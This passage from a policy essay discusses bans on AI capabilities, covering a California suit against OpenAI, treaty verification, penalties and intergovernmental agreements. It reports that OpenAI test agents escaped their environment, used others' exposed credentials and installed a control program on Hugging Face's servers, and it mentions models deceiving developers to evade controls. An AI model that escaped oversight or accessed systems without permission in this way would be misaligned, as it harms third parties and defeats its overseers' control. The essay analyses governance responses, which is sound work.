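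The state relies on two general laws, one against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and one against public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. More specific laws don't fit the case well. American hacking law mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI says it didn't intend what its agents did. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

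### What a list would have added

If California had already banned AI systems from entering a computer without its owner's permission, and made the operator liable, the state would have to prove that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers and that OpenAI was running them. OpenAI has published both facts. The state wouldn't have to prove that anyone was misled or that the testing was a public nuisance. The first clear breach might date from 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack, when agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

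Other bans would have done much less. A release ban wouldn't have applied, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. People may disagree about what counts as a release, though, since the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released". A capability ban would have needed an exemption for tests like this one. The ban on self-replication probably wouldn't have applied, since the agents installed a control program on Hugging Face's servers but OpenAI doesn't report that they installed a model there.

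The behaviour ban alone wouldn't have detected anything. To make use of the June alert, the law would also have had to require OpenAI to stop the run and notify a regulator as soon as it had evidence that agents were escaping their environment. That duty would sometimes interrupt a harmless test, but this seems minor compared with a break-in at another company. It would also mean that whoever is on call no longer has to decide whether to stop and report.

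### Checking a treaty on advanced AI

Governments that don't trust each other need evidence from outside the company and its host country. Most proposals start with chips, which are easier to find than software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) proposes tracking where AI chips are, verifying that they aren't being used for large-scale training, and certifying evaluations of models. Inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips and check them for tampering. But like the chemical weapons inspectors in Syria, they might see only the sites a government had declared.

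*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready the tools for enforcing a ban are. It gives a high rating to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers. It gives a low rating to on-chip devices that report a chip's location or restrict its use, and to AI systems that audit a developer automatically. A high rating means only that no technical obstacle remains, and governments may still refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

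The same institute has drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

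The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could undercut these limits. The research restrictions are much harder to verify, because verification depends on sources such as interviews and whistleblowers instead of equipment that inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

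*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes a less drastic proposal: AI companies would disclose how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. The main way to cheat would be to do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000.

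These methods suit limits on training much better than bans on what models do. They might not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, because a log can accurately record a security test without showing that the agents have gone outside the test.

More thorough checks may also make an agreement harder to reach. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help when instruments couldn't distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also created chances to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects AI to make this problem worse, because better analysis of monitoring data would reveal more secrets as well as more breaches. He considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and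 China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This would give both countries warning without requiring either to stop.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security in November, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can limit development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check. Daley's analysis suggests that the first claim would fail if a country expected a large lead to give it a lasting, decisive advantage. That country would have little reason to accept even monitoring, and better inspections can't create an interest in restraint. The second claim is more convincing for large training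 runs than for model behaviour, because chip records don't show how a model behaves.

### Choosing a penalty

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled users that way, the total would be $5 billion. A list of prohibited practices should define what counts as one violation, or set the fine as a share of turnover, as the EU does.

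A fine also has to be larger when a breach is less likely to be detected. Suppose a company expects to gain €100 million from a breach and sees a 10% chance of being caught. If it cares only about money, the fine has to exceed €1 billion to deter it. The EU's maximum fine of 7% of worldwide turnover reaches that level only for companies with a turnover above about €14 billion.

Withdrawal from the market can cost a company more than a fine, but it has no effect on a model that was never on sale. The equivalent for such a model is an order to stop running it. OpenAI voluntarily shut down the family of models behind the attack. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using those models was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July. If a cooperative developer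 can overlook a running model for six days, a regulator should check that a shutdown order has been followed instead of accepting the company's word.

California also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The required changes could prevent another break-in more directly than a fine, as long as somebody checks that the company makes them.

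Criminal liability could deter executives who would treat a fine as a business expense, but it could easily fall on the wrong person. The staff who let the June test continue may have thought they were making a routine decision, and the threat of prison might lead people in their position to hide the next alert. It makes more sense to reserve prosecution for people who knowingly run a forbidden system, falsify records or conceal a breach.

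The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues relies on economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to penalise states that breach it. As a last resort, members could act to disrupt a dangerous project. Export controls have some force because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN brief. They would work best against a country that depends on imported chips. Sanctions against the United States or China would also hurt the countries imposing them, and a government that had already built a forbidden model could keep running it on its existing chips.

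## Getting governments to agree on a list and keeping it current

As of 5 December 2026, governments had not agreed on a treaty that bans any AI capability. They had issued many declarations, but most of these only promise to look for limits.

### From scientists to summits

After issuing the Beijing statement in March 2024, the scientists met again in Venice that September. They proposed an international body that would get states to adopt minimum measures, including model registration and "tripwires" for dangerous capabilities. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for verifiable red lines on behaviour, defined by both what a system can do and what it tends to do. This improves on the Beijing statement's wording, "able to", because it separates a model that could copy itself from one that does.

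Governments took up the idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify risk thresholds. China attended but didn't sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was supposed to build on this work. Its declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign it.

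The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* tried to restore momentum that September, during the UN General Assembly. Its supporters include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist, a former head of the OPCW and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The campaign argues that red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. It asked for an agreement to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, 15 months later. That deadline was always more a statement of urgency than a realistic timetable, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force.

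At the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed how governments could reach agreement. The Future Society reports that they thought any universal limit on loss of control would first require the United States and China to coordinate, and that they expected governments to cite national security to avoid such limits. They suggested that, in the meantime, regulators hold companies to the limits in their own safety frameworks. This avoids the need for a negotiation, but it works only until a company rewrites its framework, as Anthropic did two months later.

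All 193 UN members then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of consultations beforehand, with over 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and skills, while most other groups put safety first. A new scientific panel of 40 members presented a report on AI's risks and benefits, but its chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue's present mandate ends with its next meeting, in May 2027.

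In November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four other organisations also signed. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no common risk limits or deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. CeSIA had hoped for much more, as its director is one of the lead organisers of the red lines campaign.

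Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Baselines could include bans, though he didn't propose a list. He leaves office at the end of December, before that deadline (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

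### What exists against the deadline

| Date | Text | Who agreed | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | All 193 UNESCO members (the United States wasn't one then) | Social scoring and mass surveillance with AI |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Nothing yet |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | The United States and China | AI control over the decision to use them |
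| November 2026 | Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies, four organisations | Nothing specific |
| November 2026 | Understanding on military AI | The United States and, by the American account, China | Major military action by AI alone |

None of these is legally binding or has an enforcement mechanism, and none covers self-replication or help with biological weapons. The campaign will almost certainly not get the agreement it asked for by its deadline. Guterres's timetable already allows for this by running to November 2027.

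Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France didn't sign that call and launched its own seven weeks later. Separate declarations add to the number of texts without bringing governments closer to a common list.

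### What governments want

**The United States** opposes binding international limits. In September 2025, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Its domestic policy is consistent with this. Tanner and colleagues explain that an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but the order is voluntary and expressly disclaims any licensing regime. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, October 2026) reported that rejection and a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

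The main reason is the race with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On that view, banning a capability would weaken America's defence. The administration also objects to limits others set on its conduct. A national security memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

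China says it wants AI kept under human control and prefers to pursue this through institutions it helps to run. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. The organization appeals to poorer countries partly because it promises them access to AI.

China has reasons both to support and to oppose a ban. According to the UN panel, the United States accounts for about 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for about 15%. A limit on the most advanced models would therefore hold back American companies first, and American sceptics suspect that this is why it appeals to Beijing. But a limit could also keep China in second place. It therefore makes sense for Beijing to endorse human control in general and leave the details for later.

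**The EU** already has a binding list, and its companies would be better off if competitors elsewhere had to obey a similar one. In Geneva, its representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU's own example is mixed, since the law that added two bans in 2026 also postponed duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Only three of the EU's 27 members had signed the Paris Call when it launched.

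**Smaller states** mostly have no frontier developers to restrain, so a ban would do their industries little harm. But they ask first for the means to build and use AI themselves, which a ban wouldn't give them. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The message included sharing AI's benefits more evenly, according to the Finnish government's summary in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

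Small states have a good reason to want international rules rather than national ones. Participants in the Athens Roundtable warned that AI providers might avoid places with strict red lines, and a company can leave Barbados much more easily than it can leave the EU. The obvious bargain would offer poorer countries computing power and a share in testing in return for supporting a common list, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. But the two countries that have most of the computing power would need to take part.

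### Why Washington and Beijing agreed on military AI

Those two countries have nevertheless agreed twice on a role for humans in military decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 19 November 2026, Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

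Talks in between had prepared the ground. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to prevent AI's misuse and abuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

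The Shenzhen understanding is much less definite than the nuclear one. Bessent described it first as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". If an AI system picks a single truck and a drone destroys it, the first version requires a person to take part, but the second probably doesn't. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is involved in every decision but may have little control over them.

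China might not describe the agreement in the same way. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

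These lines were easy to accept because they required the governments to give up almost nothing. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war without his approval, and the United States had already adopted the nuclear rule as its own policy in 2022. Both lines restrict what governments do with their own forces, so nobody has to regulate a company or measure what a model can do. Neither provides for inspections that could expose secrets. The nuclear line is also as simple as "no gas", the kind of limit Schelling thought rivals could keep.

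The same features make the two agreements poor evidence that governments could agree to ban capabilities they want to keep. Neither government would give up hacking tools in return for a line in a joint statement. During the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. A breach could also go unnoticed, because an outsider can't see whether a person or a program made a decision inside a command centre.

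The G7 countries found it fairly easy in June 2026 to promise coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual images of children, which their laws already forbid and no government wants. Unauthorised self-replication and AI help with biological weapons would be similarly easy to renounce, so bans on them are reasonable ones to try next. The two governments in the new dialogue could agree on one sentence about each. Such a statement wouldn't bind any company, but each government could then write the ban into its own law and point to the other's promise when its developers complained about unfair competition.

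### How existing lists change

A list that takes years to negotiate may be out of date by the time it takes effect, so the drafter has to decide at the start who will be allowed to change it.

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending, and to report to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but changing the list of bans requires full legislation. This division is sensible because a ban takes away more freedom than the duties attached to high-risk uses. But legislation is slow, and the Act itself took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

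Legislators added the 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes to a simplification package that was already under negotiation. The package became law about six months after the Commission opened its investigation into Grok's images. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, complained that the additions bypassed the yearly review. This is a fair objection to the method, though nothing in the Act stops legislators from amending the list whenever they like. A review would compare several candidates and the evidence for each, whereas legislators responding to a scandal take up whichever practice is in the news. A dangerous capability that hasn't yet hurt anyone would never get onto the list that way. Legislators could also use such a package to remove a ban just as quickly.

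The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is more modest. Article 16 obliges each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties only have to consider a ban, and each decides for itself which uses qualify, so there is no common list. They also needn't apply the convention to activities that protect national security. Still, a government can be embarrassed by the conclusion it reaches. The duty would be much stronger if the convention also required governments to publish each assessment, with reasons, by a fixed date.

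The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most carefully designed procedure. Changing the ban itself requires an amendment conference at which no member votes against, followed by ratification by every member that voted in favour. Changing the schedules of chemicals is far easier. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who evaluates it, and the 41-member Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the Council favours the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, all the members decide, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

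The members first used this procedure to add chemicals after the Salisbury attack of March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents in October 2018, and Russia responded with its own proposal. The members adopted versions of both in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The delay affected only declarations and inspections, because the general purpose criterion already covered Novichoks.

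### Lists that lag and lists that loosen

An outdated list can fail to cover a new danger or keep forbidding something harmless. But if a list is easy to update, somebody may loosen it just as a developer is about to violate it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already done this with their own rules on self-replication.

| Method | Example | How it can lag | How it can loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated experts | Britain's temporary drug bans | Experts wait for firm evidence | Industry influences their choice or their advice |
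| Fixed review dates | The AI Act's yearly assessment | Nobody has to act on the findings | Each review is a new chance to lobby |
| Expiry clauses | The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons | Drafters put off corrections until the expiry date | The ban lapses if nobody renews it |
| Technical annexes | The chemical weapons schedules | One objection can delay a change | A change of test or number guts the rule unnoticed |

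Expiry clauses are the most dangerous of these for a serious ban. At The Hague in 1899, governments renounced dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. When they considered renewing the ban in 1907, aircraft had become more promising, and Germany and France were among the powers that declined to sign. Within eight years, airships were bombing cities. The ban expired just as the weapon was becoming useful, and a ban on an AI capability could easily do the same. Expiry clauses suit emergency measures better, because the risk there is that a hasty ban will outlive its purpose.

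British ministers can, after consulting a scientific advisory council, ban a new drug for up to a year while they decide whether to ban it permanently. An AI regulator could have a similar power to forbid a newly discovered capability for twelve months, after which the ban would lapse unless Parliament confirmed it. This would allow a faster response than ordinary legislation without letting officials ban products permanently.

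Regulators should have to loosen a limit more slowly than they can tighten it. Suppose an annex forbids the release of any model that raises novices' success at certain laboratory tasks by more than ten percentage points. A company's new model raises it by twelve, and the company argues, perhaps correctly, that the limit is too cautious and should be fifteen. If the regulator can raise the limit that week, it can do the same for every later model that exceeds it, and the limit won't block any release. The law could instead delay any relaxation until a year after the regulator publishes its reasons, and never apply it to a model that developers have already tested. The American constitution similarly delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election, so that they can't vote themselves an immediate raise.

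If the limit was too cautious, the delay keeps a useful model off the market for a year or longer, and its developer may never recover the cost. That is tolerable for a ban on help with weapons, but a three-month delay might be enough for a ban on companion apps that plead with users to stay.

A statute or treaty should state the purpose of a ban, with no expiry date, and leave the tests and numbers to an annex. Keeping the annex current requires evidence. The Future Society suggests using records of AI incidents to identify and refine red lines, and Guterres wants countries to share information about near misses as well. The channel between Washington and Beijing could carry some of this information, if the two governments use it. The UN's scientific panel could assess the evidence every year, but its chairs won't recommend policies, so a treaty would still have to name the body that decides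 when to change a number.
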